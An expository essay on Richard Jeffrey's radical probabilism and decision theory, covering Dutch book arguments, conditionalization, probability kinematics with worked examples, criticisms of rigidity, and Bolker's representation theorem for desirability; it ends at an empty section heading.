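# Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and radical probabilism, and what they anticipated about updating and utility

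## Belief, evidence and utility before Jeffrey

Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher who changed two parts of Bayesian theory, which uses probability to describe rational belief and choice. His theory allows beliefs to change without any proposition becoming certain. It also assigns utility to propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts, whereas earlier theorists had assigned it to complete outcomes. Since 2020, researchers on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) have claimed that Jeffrey had already worked out much of what they need. To assess that claim, we start with the theory he inherited.

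### Degrees of belief and bets

A degree of belief, or credence, measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy worked out the idea independently in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, the year after he died at 26. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930, according to the chapter *The subjective theory*.

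Both men tied belief to betting. Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) explains the link with a ticket that pays $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing if there was not. Someone who thinks $1 is a fair price to buy or sell the ticket at has a credence of 1/10 in life on Mars. If her fair price for the same ticket on intelligent life is one cent, her credence in that is 1/1000. Even if she has no exact price for either ticket, she cannot sensibly think intelligent life more probable than life, because intelligent life implies life.

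Jeffrey argued that statistics alone cannot settle these probabilities, because someone has to judge which statistics bear on the case, and that judgment is itself a matter of credence. He illustrated this with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. About 49% of recorded births have been girls. In the puzzle, a "goy" is a girl born before the 22nd century or a boy born after it begins. Every girl so far has been a goy and no boy has, so 49% of recorded births have been goys too. If we use these frequencies as probabilities, the first child of the 22nd century has a 49% probability of being a girl and a 49% probability of being a goy. But a goy born in that century is a boy, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

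The usual argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Jeffrey's example is an election in which exactly three of the candidates are sages. Suppose a woman will buy or sell $1 tickets on the three sages at 20, 15 and 10 cents, and a $1 ticket on "a sage will win" at 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her the 60-cent ticket and buys the other three from her for a total of 45 cents. If a sage wins, she collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another, and if no sage wins, no ticket pays, so she loses 15 cents either way. If she had priced the general ticket below 45 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades. Given her other prices, she avoids a sure loss only if she prices the general ticket at 45 cents. This is what the additivity law requires, since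 it says that the probability of a hypothesis that can be true in several incompatible ways is the sum of the probabilities of those ways.

*On rereading Savage* (2021), an essay on the statistician Leonard Savage, states the Ramsey–de Finetti theorem: betting prices are coherent, meaning that no Dutch book is possible, if and only if they satisfy the axioms of finitely additive probability.

Following Brian Skyrms's reading of Ramsey, Jeffrey treated the 15-cent loss mainly as a way of dramatizing an inconsistency. The general ticket and the bundle of three pay the same in every possible case, so a person who prices them differently has put two values on one thing, even if she never bets. Jeffrey also acknowledged that nobody may live to cash a ticket on a hypothesis about Mars. The argument applies directly to ball games and lotteries, but it extends to hypotheses about planets only if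 the laws of probability are the same for all hypotheses, which he found plausible but did not prove.

### Conditional probability

An example adapted from Jeffrey's book illustrates the rest of the theory of belief. Someone will draw a ball blindly from one of two urns. Three quarters of the balls in urn 1 are black, as are half of those in urn 2, and the odds are 2:1 that the ball comes from urn 2. The probability that the ball is black is then (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 7/12.

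The figure 3/4 in that sum is a conditional probability, P(black|urn 1). In betting terms it is the fair price of a $1 bet on black that lapses, with a full refund, if the ball comes from urn 2. De Finetti showed that these prices have to fit with the ordinary ones. The refundable ticket costs 75 cents. A package of two plain tickets makes exactly the same payments: one worth $1 if the ball is black and from urn 1, and one worth 75 cents if the ball is from urn 2. So the package must cost 75 cents too. The ticket on urn 2 is worth 2/3 of 75 cents, or 50 cents, which leaves 25 cents for the ticket on "black and from urn 1". And 1/4 is indeed 3/4 × 1/3. In general:

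P(H and D) = P(H|D) × P(D)

Dividing both sides of the product rule by P(D) gives P(H|D) = P(H and D)/P(D) whenever P(D) is above zero. Many textbooks define conditional probability as this quotient, but Jeffrey did not. He took the product rule to connect two distinct sorts of judgment, conditional and unconditional. A person can judge that a coin, if tossed, has probability 1/2 of landing heads, yet have no particular credence that anyone will toss it, in which case there is no value of P(D) to divide by.

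### Conditionalization and its assumptions

The ball is now drawn, and it is black. Before the draw, P(urn 1|black) was (1/4)/(7/12) = 3/7. Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E for certain, one replaces P(A) with the old P(A|E) for every A. The credence that the ball came from urn 1 therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/7. A white ball would have lowered it to 1/5. On the classical Bayesian view, every rational change of belief has this form.

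Nothing in the betting argument above requires it. Suppose that the woman sees the black ball and now gives urn 1 a credence of 9/10 and urn 2 a credence of 1/10. Those numbers are coherent. Her credences before the draw were coherent as well. A bookmaker who deals with her only before the draw, or only after it, cannot make a book against her. The axioms relate credences that a person holds at one time, and this goes for conditional credences too: her old figure of 3/7 was a price, set before the draw, for a bet that lapses if the ball is white. It was no promise about what she would think later. (Ian Hacking pressed this gap in 1967, and the arguments meant to close it, with bets placed at both times, are a later story.)

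So when is conditionalization right? Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gave an exact answer. Let p be the old credences and q the new ones, with p(E) and q(E) both above zero. Then q(H) = p(H|E) for every H if and only if

- q(E) = 1, and
- q(H|E) = p(H|E) for every H.

To prove this, note that if q(E) = 1, then q(H) = q(H|E). If credences conditional on E have not changed, q(H|E) = p(H|E), so q(H) = p(H|E). Conversely, p(H|E), as a function of H, gives E probability 1 and agrees with p conditional on E. The woman with the 9/10 is certain of black, as the rule requires, but her credence in urn 1 conditional on black has risen from 3/7 to 9/10.

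The classical view assumes that a person's beliefs are coherent at each moment, that experience makes some proposition E certain, that credences conditional on E stay fixed, and that nothing else ever changes what she believes. The Dutch book argument in which all bets are made at one time supports only the first assumption. As just proved, the first three together yield conditionalization. The fourth does not follow from them and is a separate claim about what rational learning is. It excludes changes of belief that come from thinking longer or meeting a new idea. Jeffrey's updating rule keeps credences conditional on E fixed but does not require E to become certain.

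Once P(E) = 1, P(E|F) = 1 for every F with positive probability, so no later conditionalization can lower the probability of E. If someone sees a dark green ball in bad light and conditionalizes on "the ball is black", they can't correct the mistake by conditionalizing again.

### The certain foundation

Some philosophers thought that certainty was unavoidable. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain". A hypothesis is probable given some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it must be supported by further evidence, and Lewis held that unless this chain ends in something certain, nothing in it has any support. Hans Reichenbach held instead that probability never needs a foundation of certainty.

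For Lewis, the chain of justification ended in sense experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* illustrates his view with a person looking at a table. She is immediately aware of highly specific sensuous qualities, and on this view how the thing looks to her is beyond doubt. Her further judgment that a table is there carries expectations that are only likely, such as that something will feel hard if she reaches out her hand.

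Rudolf Carnap, the logical empiricist under whom Jeffrey studied, gave evidence a similar place in a more formal theory. His inductive logic centred on a function c(h, e), the degree to which an evidence sentence e confirms a hypothesis h. To apply it, a person takes e to be a sentence reporting everything she has observed, and the value of c(h, e) is the degree to which she should believe h. The function does not allow for an e that she only half believes. Conditionalization fits both accounts well, because Lewis's given or Carnap's e supplies the proposition that becomes certain, and the rule then determines her new degrees of belief in other propositions.

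James M. Joyce reports in his biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* that Jeffrey often quoted Lewis's sentence to contrast it with his own view. Jeffrey thought that the data people get from experience are typically ambiguous and uncertain, and that credences should reflect this directly. The regress argument does not refute him as it stands, because it assumes that a credence is reasonable only if it rests on some other proposition, and someone may deny that assumption.

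### Expected utility and Savage's omelette

The Mars tickets measure belief by assuming the value of money is known. In their work on game theory in the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead assumed that probabilities were known and used them to measure value. If a person is indifferent between some consequence and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best consequence and a 30% chance of the worst, that consequence has a utility of 7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 10. *On rereading Savage* explains that Savage's achievement was to derive subjective probability and subjective utility together from axioms about preference.

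Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, began from states of the world, consequences and acts, where a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. In his example, five good eggs are already in the bowl for an omelette, and the cook must either use or waste a sixth, which may be rotten. Savage gave no numbers, so the utilities in brackets are only one possible set.

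| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. If the cook gives the egg a 90% chance of being good, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, against 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for throwing the egg away. At 80%, the saucer is best, with 8.6 against 8.0 for the bowl and 7.2 for throwing it away. The bowl and the saucer have equal expected utility at 7/8. The probabilities of the states are the same for every act.

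Jeffrey (1977) exaggerated slightly when, in *Savage's Omelet*, he called the omelet example the only one in "the book that made Bayesian decision theory respectable". Savage also describes a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate were going to win and would buy it if the Democrat were, and who therefore buys it without knowing which. Savage called the principle behind this the sure-thing principle. He also required preference to be a simple ordering, meaning that of any two acts, at least one is not preferred to the other, and the ranking never runs in a circle. From postulates of this kind he proved that a person who satisfies them ranks acts as if by expected utility. He offered them mainly as a standard, "to police my own decisions for consistency", and admitted that he could not really refute someone who preferred to follow their own taste instead.

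Formally, an act in this theory is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl assigns a six-egg omelette to the state in which the egg is good and no omelette to the state in which it is rotten. Two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage divides the states further, into four, so that each act has a definite result in each state. If she would make toast after a disaster, "break into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" becomes a separate act. The teaching handout *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* extends this with the example of a pizzeria that may or may not be open, and points out that changing the states or outcomes changes the acts.

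Savage recognized that his theory, taken to the limit, would require a person to choose one policy for her whole life, in every detail, considering every possible state of the world. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and noted that people cannot even plan a picnic that way. In practice they limit each decision to a "small world", and he said he was unable to formulate criteria for choosing one.

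Jeffrey avoided two features of Savage's framework by treating acts, states and consequences alike as propositions. First, Savage assigns probabilities only to states and sets of states, so acts have none. The cook can have a credence that the egg is rotten, but the theory cannot represent her credence that she will break it into the bowl. Second, Savage's proof needs a ranking of far more acts than anyone could perform. Acts are functions from states to consequences, so six consequences and two states give 6 × 6 = 36 acts, of which the cook can perform only three. She must also rank the other 33, including one that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and ruins everything if it is good, and another that yields a six-egg omelette either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with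 Savage's result.

### Jeffrey's career

Jeffrey became interested in philosophy as a student in Boston, when he read a book by Carnap. After serving in the Navy during the war, he went to Chicago to work with Carnap. He took his MA in 1952, designed computers at MIT, and completed a doctorate at Princeton in 1957 under the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. He finished *The Logic of Decision* (1965) during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study, where Kurt Gödel had invited him, and taught at Princeton from 1974 to 1999. His other main books are *Computability and Logic* (1974, with George Boolos), the collection *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992) and *Subjective Probability*. According to Stadler's *Remembering Dick Jeffrey*, he completed the last of these the day before he died.

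## Learning from uncertain evidence: probability kinematics, 1957–1968

Jeffrey began developing a more general rule than conditionalization in his Princeton dissertation, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957). He devoted a chapter of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), "Probability Kinematics", to the rule. In *Probable Knowledge* (1968), he set out the philosophical view behind it, arguing that knowledge matters less than philosophers generally suppose and that they should rely on the concept of belief instead. According to *The kinematics of belief and desire*, he regarded probability kinematics and the decision theory of his 1965 book as his two most important contributions to philosophy.

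### A piece of cloth by candlelight

In Jeffrey's best-known example, a man looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, his credences are .30 that it is green, .30 that it is blue and .40 that it is violet. Afterward they are .70, .25 and .05. He thinks the cloth will sell tomorrow with probability .4 if it is green or blue, and .8 if it is violet.

Conditionalizing on a proposition about the colour won't produce this change, because he has neither become certain of a colour nor ruled one out. If he conditionalized on "the cloth is green or blue", he would give green and blue probability 1/2 each and violet 0.

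But the glance gave him evidence only about the colour of this cloth, not about how well cloth of each colour sells, so he has no reason to alter the figures .4, .4 and .8. He can combine them with his new credences in the colours.

| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Probability of sale, given the colour | Colour and sale, before | Colour and sale, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .30 | .70 | .4 | .12 | .28 |
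| Blue | .30 | .25 | .4 | .12 | .10 |
| Violet | .40 | .05 | .8 | .32 | .04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | .56 | .42 |

His credence that the cloth will sell falls from .56 to .42, mostly because he now thinks the cloth is very unlikely to be violet, the colour that sells best.

### The rule

Let E₁, …, Eₙ be a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and suppose that each has some positive probability before the observation. The observation changes the probabilities of the Eᵢ. Rigidity is the condition that it leaves every probability conditional on them alone: P_new(A|Eᵢ) = P_old(A|Eᵢ) for every proposition A and every i. Jeffrey's rule then follows in two lines:

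P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_new(A|Eᵢ) × P_new(Eᵢ), by the law of total probability

P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_old(A|Eᵢ) × P_new(Eᵢ), by rigidity

If one member of the partition, E₁, gets a new probability of 1, the others get 0 and the sum reduces to P_old(A|E₁), which is conditionalization. Conditionalization requires both certainty and rigidity. Jeffrey dropped the certainty requirement and extended rigidity to every member of the partition.

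The new probability of A is a weighted average of the old conditional probabilities, so a glance that bears only on the cloth's colour cannot move the man's credence in a sale below .4 or above .8.

Jeffrey gave a medical example in *Probability*, the first chapter of a textbook draft that he put online in the 1990s. A histopathologist examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour and is sure that exactly one of three diagnoses is correct. After the examination, her credence is 1/3 in islet cell carcinoma, 1/6 in ductal cell carcinoma and 1/2 in a benign tumour. Her probabilities for five-year survival given these diagnoses are .4, .6 and .9, and the examination does not change them. Her new credence that the patient will survive five years is therefore (.4 × 1/3) + (.6 × 1/6) + (.9 × 1/2), or about .683. The example does not include her earlier credences about the diagnosis, and the calculation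 does not need them, so she may have had no definite ones.

A second version of the rule suits people who are vague in a different way. In *Decision*, a later chapter of the same draft, Jeffrey wrote f(Eᵢ) for the factor by which the probability of Eᵢ changes, P_new(Eᵢ)/P_old(Eᵢ). Then

f(A) = Σᵢ f(Eᵢ) × P_old(Eᵢ|A)

The factors for green, blue and violet in the candlelight example are 7/3, 5/6 and 1/8. The old probabilities of the three colours, conditional on the cloth selling, are 3/14, 3/14 and 8/14. The average of the factors, weighted by these probabilities, is 3/4, which matches the fall in the probability of a sale from .56 to .42. Someone who can judge how much more or less probable each colour has become can use this version without having exact credences in the colours before or after the glance.

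The word "kinematics" comes from the design of mechanisms. A kinematic analysis treats rods and gears as perfectly rigid, so they transmit motion without bending or delay, whereas a dynamic analysis also takes forces into account. In Jeffrey's metaphor, the conditional probabilities are the rods. When the credence in violet changes, the credence in a sale changes with it, but the conditional probabilities connecting them stay the same. He added that rigidity, like the load limit of a bridge, holds only within rough bounds.

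The conditional probabilities are rigid in one direction only. The man's probability of a sale given violet stays at .8 throughout, but his probability of violet given a sale drops from .32/.56, or 57%, to .04/.42, or a little under 10%. In general, if the probabilities of A given C and given not-C stay fixed while the odds on C change, the probabilities of C given A and given not-A must change too.

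The rule also lets people correct their mistakes. Suppose the man carries the cloth to a window the next morning and his credences become .02 for green, .03 for blue and .95 for violet. His credence in a sale rises to .78. Had he conditionalized on "the cloth is green" the night before, he could not have corrected his mistake, like the person who took the dark green ball for a black one.

### When rigidity fails

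Rigidity is an assumption about a particular observation, and anyone who uses the rule has to judge whether it holds. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* gives the usual reason for accepting it, using a variant of the candlelight case in which the question is whether a sock is yours or your roommate's. The look of the cloth is evidence about its colour, but not about how colour bears on whose sock it is.

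That reason is not always available. In Jeffrey's counterexample, half the green jelly beans in a bag are lime and half are mint. A woman pulls out a bean and sees that it is green and what shade of green it is. She knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so her credence in mint should be 2/3. Conditionalizing on "the bean is green" would give 1/2. She has become certain that the bean is green, but conditionalizing on that gives the wrong answer because seeing the shade changed her credence in mint given green. If a reliable informant had sent her a telegram that said only "Green", she would have learned nothing about the shade, and 1/2 would have been right.

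Jeffrey showed that rigidity relative to a proposition D holds exactly when the odds between any two propositions that each imply D stay the same. The woman had thought the two shades of green equally likely, but one look at the bean ruled one of them out, so the condition fails for "green". It can still hold for a partition that separates the shades.

In the candlelight example, the partition "violet" and "not violet" gives the man the right probability of a sale but the wrong probability of green. Suppose his new probabilities for the two cells are .05 and .95. Green and blue cloth are equally likely to sell, so the probability of a sale is still (.8 × .05) + (.4 × .95) = .42. But his old probability of green given "not violet" was 1/2, so the rule gives green a new probability of .475, when his actual credence is .70. If the candle also shows him a moth hole, even the partition into three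 colours is too coarse, because the hole makes green cloth less likely to sell than he had thought.

Rigidity holds trivially if the man divides the possibilities so finely that each member of the partition settles every question he has, including whether the cloth will sell. But he then has to supply all the new probabilities himself, and the rule has nothing left to calculate. A useful partition separates only the possibilities that the observation helped him tell apart. Finding one takes judgment about what he has just learned.

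Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, notes that Jeffrey himself denied that rigidity holds in general, and adds that it can fail when a change in someone's beliefs gives them grounds for changing their conditional beliefs too. He concludes that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule are tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference. The jelly bean example supports this conclusion, since the woman's starting credences and the fact that the bean is green do not together determine what she should now think about its flavour.

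Philosophers are still working on such cases. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, considers people who learn that E is true and, in doing so, change their minds about how it is true. The jelly bean seems to be such a case, since its shade is the way it is green. Yablo's proposed rule, "active conditioning", generalizes conditionalization in Jeffrey's style. It lets an observation change both the probability of E and the probability, given E, of each way E might be true. Jeffrey's own later work went further and allowed for belief changes without a rigid partition.

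### Putting an experience into a sentence

A defender of the classical view can reply that the man with the candle did become certain that the cloth looked to him the way it did. Call this proposition L. Suppose that before the glance he gave L a probability of .56 if the cloth was green, .20 if it was blue and .03 if it was violet. His overall probability for L was then .24, and conditionalizing on L gives him credences of .70, .25 and .05 in the three colours, as in Jeffrey's example. If the look of the cloth bears on the sale only through its colour, he also gets .42 for the sale. Jeffrey's rule would then be a convenient shortcut for people who don't want to write L down. C. I. Lewis would also have his certain foundation back, since L describes the kind of immediate appearance he had in mind.

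Jeffrey answered that there is usually no such proposition for the man to conditionalize on. He wrote in *Decision* that our vocabulary for what we sense "is no match for our visual, auditory, etc. sensitivities", so a description such as "it looked greenish in a dim yellow light" would fit many different glances that should lead the man to different credences.

Jeffrey's own example was an encounter on Broadway. He and his wife saw police, cameramen and a slight, distinguished man with a moustache. They smiled tentatively, the man came over and shook hands, and someone gave them campaign badges. By the end they had no doubt that they had met David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. They had not reached that conviction by describing their sensations, and Jeffrey saw no hope of composing sentences about the sensations that would raise its probability step by step. The propositions they could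 state were about the people on the street, and these were uncertain, since the men in uniform might have been actors.

Conditionalization needs more than a sentence the man can assert after the glance, such as "It looked like this," a simpler sentence the classical side could try. It needs a credence in L from before the glance, and credences in L given each colour. He could hardly have had these if he had no way of thinking about that exact look until he saw it. The numbers .56, .20 and .03 came from working backwards from the result. A theorist modelling the man can always add a proposition of this sort and choose probabilities that fit, but the man cannot use it to find out what he should believe.

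I think, then, that the two sides are partly answering different questions, and that Jeffrey has the better of the argument about what a person can do with the propositions they have. His argument depends on the evidence being hard to state, though, and some evidence arrives as a sentence. Weisberg discusses a case of this kind that Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin parachutes into a field with four equal quadrants and gives each of them a probability of 1/4. Her base radios that it gives east odds of 3:1 over west, supposing that she has landed in the northern half. She seems to have learned a conditional probability and no new distribution over a partition, so it is unclear how to apply Jeffrey's rule. Weisberg favours the reply that she should simply conditionalize on the fact that the base sent that report. This is the classical move again, and here it is much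 more plausible, because she can say exactly what she heard. (It has a counterpart for computer programs, which can conditionalize on having received a particular message; that version belongs with the work on logical induction.)

### Where the new probabilities come from

Bogen (2013), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Jeffrey with doing what Lewis thought impossible by showing how to use uncertain evidence to readjust probabilities. Bogen is right about the readjustment, but Lewis wanted to know what makes a belief reasonable. The man's credence of .42 in a sale is only as reasonable as his move to .70, .25 and .05.

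The philosopher Isaac Levi objected on this point. His complaint against Jeffrey, whose rule he criticized in *Probability Kinematics* (1967), was that the rule takes the new probabilities of the partition as given and does not determine which ones are justified. Imagine a second man who starts with the same credences, takes the same glance at the same cloth, and comes away with .05 for green, .05 for blue and .90 for violet. His credence in a sale goes up to .76. He has applied the rule as correctly as the first man, and nothing in it counts against him. (Weisberg also lists Levi among the critics who objected that the result of two such changes can depend on their order, which became one of the main tests of the rule.)

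Weisberg explains that Jeffrey's rule is nearly vacuous without some limit on its inputs. If there are finitely many possibilities, a person can treat each one as a member of the partition, assign it any new probability they like, and so move from almost any set of credences to any other. Conditionalization has a similar but smaller gap, because it does not determine when a proposition counts as evidence. A person who conditionalizes has to decide only which proposition they have learned, and their old credences fix the rest. Jeffrey's rule requires them to choose a partition and a probability for each member.

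Jeffrey replied that responding to experience with suitable degrees of belief is a skill people acquire by training. A child who has learned the word "blue", for example, can recognize a blue cloth in sunlight, but she has also learned to be less sure by candlelight or when the colour is close to green. The histopathologist has trained for years to do something similar with slides. Her judgment may be excellent even if she cannot state a rule that leads from what she sees to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

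He did not expect probability theory to replace this skill. "Mere logic does not tell us how to make up our minds", Jeffrey (1999) wrote in the introductory note to his online draft. In his view, logic helps people spot inconsistencies but does not show which consistent opinions are more reasonable. For that, people rely on standards that come from their continuing experience with methods of inquiry.

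Jeffrey here concedes Levi's main point, that the rule does not justify its inputs, but denies that it should. That seems fair to me for a rule of coherence, since deductive logic does not determine which premises to accept either. But Jeffrey still needs to explain how a skilled judge differs from a merely confident one, and "training" is only the start of an explanation, because people can be trained badly. A track record can help show the difference. If the histopathologist gives "benign" a probability of 1/2 on each of a hundred slides and ninety of the tumours turn out to be malignant, she has reason to change how she reads slides. The second man can check his cloth in daylight at the window. Neither check requires certainty, since the later diagnosis and the look in daylight could also be wrong.

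## Utility attached to propositions: The Logic of Decision and Bolker's theorem, 1965–1967

The man with the candle ended up with a credence of .42 that his cloth would sell. Whether he should lower the price also depends on how much he wants to sell it. In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey treated acts, states of the world and consequences all as propositions, and gave every proposition two numbers, a probability and a desirability. "I lower the price", "the cloth is green" and "the cloth sells" therefore belong to the same set, and choosing an act means deciding to make a proposition true.

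Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* why Jeffrey did not want a fixed division between states and consequences. A farmer treats rain as a state of the world, but a shaman who dances for rain treats it as a consequence. Jeffrey let whoever applies the theory draw the line where it helps.

Preference then compares propositions as pieces of news. A farmer can prefer rain tomorrow to a dry day although she has no influence on the weather, because she would be happier to learn that it was going to rain. The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome its truth would be, given everything else she believes. Jeffrey defined it in *Decision* as a conditional expectation of utility, des(A) = E(u|A), which is the average utility of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. He applied the same definition to acts. Joyce, in *Why We Still Need the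 Logic of Decision*, describes the result as advice to choose acts that provide evidence of desirable results. (This gets the theory into trouble with Newcomb's problem, in which an act is good news about something it cannot affect.)

### The desirability axiom

If X and Y are incompatible and both have positive probability, then

des(X or Y) = [P(X)des(X) + P(Y)des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The weights P(X)/[P(X) + P(Y)] and P(Y)/[P(X) + P(Y)] are the probabilities of X and of Y, given that one of them is true.

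One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that a swimmer may get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp may drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that a woman gives a probability of .38 to swimming without cramp, which has a desirability of 10 for her, and a probability of .02 to swimming and getting cramp, which has a desirability of –10. Then

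des(swim) = [(.38 × 10) + (.02 × –10)] / .40 = 9

She may have judged the –10 directly or calculated it. If 1% of swims with cramp end in drowning, with a desirability of –1,000, and the rest have a desirability of 0, the average is –10. She could then divide the drownings according to who would be left to look after her children, and continue dividing cases indefinitely. She could also have judged the swim to be worth 9 without considering separate cases at all. The axiom requires only that her figures be consistent, so if she accepts 10, –10 and the two probabilities, she must value the swim at 9.

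So she never has to evaluate a complete possible world, in which every question has an answer. The definition E(u|A) does use utilities of complete worlds, but the axiom relates the desirabilities of propositions directly to one another, and the theory needs nothing more basic.

It also makes no difference how she divides up the swim. If she thinks that the water is as likely to be warm as cold, and values a warm swim at 11 and a cold one at 7, she gets 9 again. In general, for any act A and any partition of states S,

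des(A) = Σ P(S|A) × des(A and S)

and every partition gives the same total, as *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* points out. Savage had no criteria for choosing a "small world", but in Jeffrey's theory a coarse description and a fine one belong to the same algebra, and a coherent person gets the same answer from both.

The axiom can also expose mistakes in reasoning about preference. One natural mistake is to assume that someone who prefers A to B should prefer the falsity of B to the falsity of A. Jeffrey's counterexample is a man who lives by the motto "death before dishonour" and means to kill himself if he is dishonoured. A is the proposition that he is dead tomorrow, and B is the proposition that he is dishonoured today.

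| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonoured and dead | .33 | 0 |
| Dead but not dishonoured | .33 | 1 |
| Dishonoured but alive | .01 | –100 |
| Neither | .33 | 10 |

Death has a desirability of .5 and dishonour about –2.9, so he prefers death to dishonour. But staying alive has a desirability of about 6.8, against 5.5 for not being dishonoured, so he also prefers staying alive to keeping his honour. The two preferences are consistent because he is almost certain that he will not live on in dishonour. If he learns that he will be alive tomorrow, he can infer that he has very probably kept his honour.

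It is convenient to give a desirability of 0 to the proposition T that is true in every case, such as "it will rain or it won't", because it is no news. Then P(X)des(X) + P(not-X)des(not-X) = 0. If X would be good news, not-X must be bad news, and the two desirabilities determine the probabilities. A farmer who gives rain a desirability of 1 and a dry week –3 must think rain three times as probable as a dry week.

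### A quotient of two measures

Let v(X) be the product P(X) × des(X). For the swim without cramp, v is 3.8, for the swim with cramp it is –.2, and for the swim as a whole it is their sum, 3.6. The function v is a signed measure, which means that it adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does but can be negative. Desirability is the quotient v(X)/P(X), so it averages rather than adds, like the average mark in an exam, which is the total of the marks divided by the number of students. When two classes merge, the totals add and so do the numbers of students, and the new average lies between the old ones.

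The mathematician Ethan Bolker was studying functions of this kind when Jeffrey was writing his book. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls that he had hoped to prove theorems about quantum mechanics, where expected values also average but a different structure replaces the ordinary algebra of propositions. He never came close to proving them, but he did prove the result Jeffrey needed, in his 1965 Harvard dissertation and in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). Bolker then stated and interpreted the result for decision theorists in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

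Jeffrey needed a representation theorem. The desirability axiom assumes that a person already has numerical probabilities and desirabilities, but most people could more easily say which of two pieces of news they would prefer. Savage had shown that suitable numbers exist if a person's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates. Bolker asked what conditions a ranking of propositions must meet for such numbers to exist.

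### Bolker's axioms

Some of the axioms concern the algebra, the collection of propositions that the person ranks. It contains the negation of each of its members and the disjunction ("X or Y") of any two. It is complete, meaning that it also contains the disjunction of any set of incompatible members, however large. It is also atomless, meaning that every proposition in it except the contradiction follows from a stronger, non-contradictory one that is also in it. For example, the proposition that someone swims can be divided by whether they get a cramp, then by whether they drown, and so on without end. So no proposition in the algebra picks out exactly one possible world. The person ranks everything in it except the contradiction, which can never be news.

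The ranking must satisfy four conditions.

*Ordering.* The person's preferences form a simple ordering, as Savage also required.

*Averaging.* If X and Y are incompatible and she prefers X to Y, she ranks "X or Y" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between them, she is also indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".

*Continuity* means that her evaluation cannot jump at the limit of a series of weaker and weaker propositions, or of stronger and stronger ones. For example, "the drought ends within a week", "within two weeks" and so on get weaker and weaker, and their limit is "the drought ends some day". If the limit of either kind of series ranks strictly between two other propositions, so does every member of the series from some point on.

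*Impartiality.* This condition is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose that X and Y are incompatible and both have a desirability of 10, and that Z, which is incompatible with both, has a desirability of 0 and a probability of .2. If X and Y each have a probability of .2, "X or Z" and "Y or Z" both have a desirability of 5. If the probability of Y is .3 instead, the desirability of "Y or Z" rises to 6, because Y is now more likely than Z. Someone who knows only the woman's ranking can therefore tell whether she thinks X and Y equally probable, by checking whether she ranks "X or Z" and "Y or Z" level. Impartiality requires this test to have the same result for any third proposition that is incompatible with X and Y and not ranked level with them. If Y has a probability of .3 and Z is replaced by a proposition with a desirability of 20 and a probability of .2, the two disjunctions have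 desirabilities of 15 and 14, so the test still shows that X and Y are not equally probable.

The averaging axiom resembles the often-criticized independence axiom in other versions of expected utility theory. Broome calls averaging much weaker, because independence covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, while averaging covers only disjunctions, in which each proposition keeps the probability it already has. The averaging axiom does exclude propositions with a probability of zero, since the disjunction of X with such a proposition would be exactly as desirable as X. Bolker answered that one can leave these propositions out of the algebra.

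If a ranking meets all these conditions, Bolker's existence theorem guarantees a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that the person ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when v(X)/P(X) ≥ v(Y)/P(Y). Defining des as v/P then yields the desirability axiom, so a single ranking of news gives numbers for both belief and desire.

Bolker also worked out how much of this depends on impartiality. From averaging and continuity alone, he proved that there is a function J(x, X) of a number x and a proposition X that adds up over incompatible propositions, increases with x, and equals zero exactly when x is the desirability of X. He named it the "jeffrey function". Impartiality gives it the special form

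J(x, X) = x × P(X) – v(X)

which equals zero when x = v(X)/P(X). Without impartiality, a person's preferences can still average, but there may be no probability measure behind the averages.

### One ranking, many probabilities

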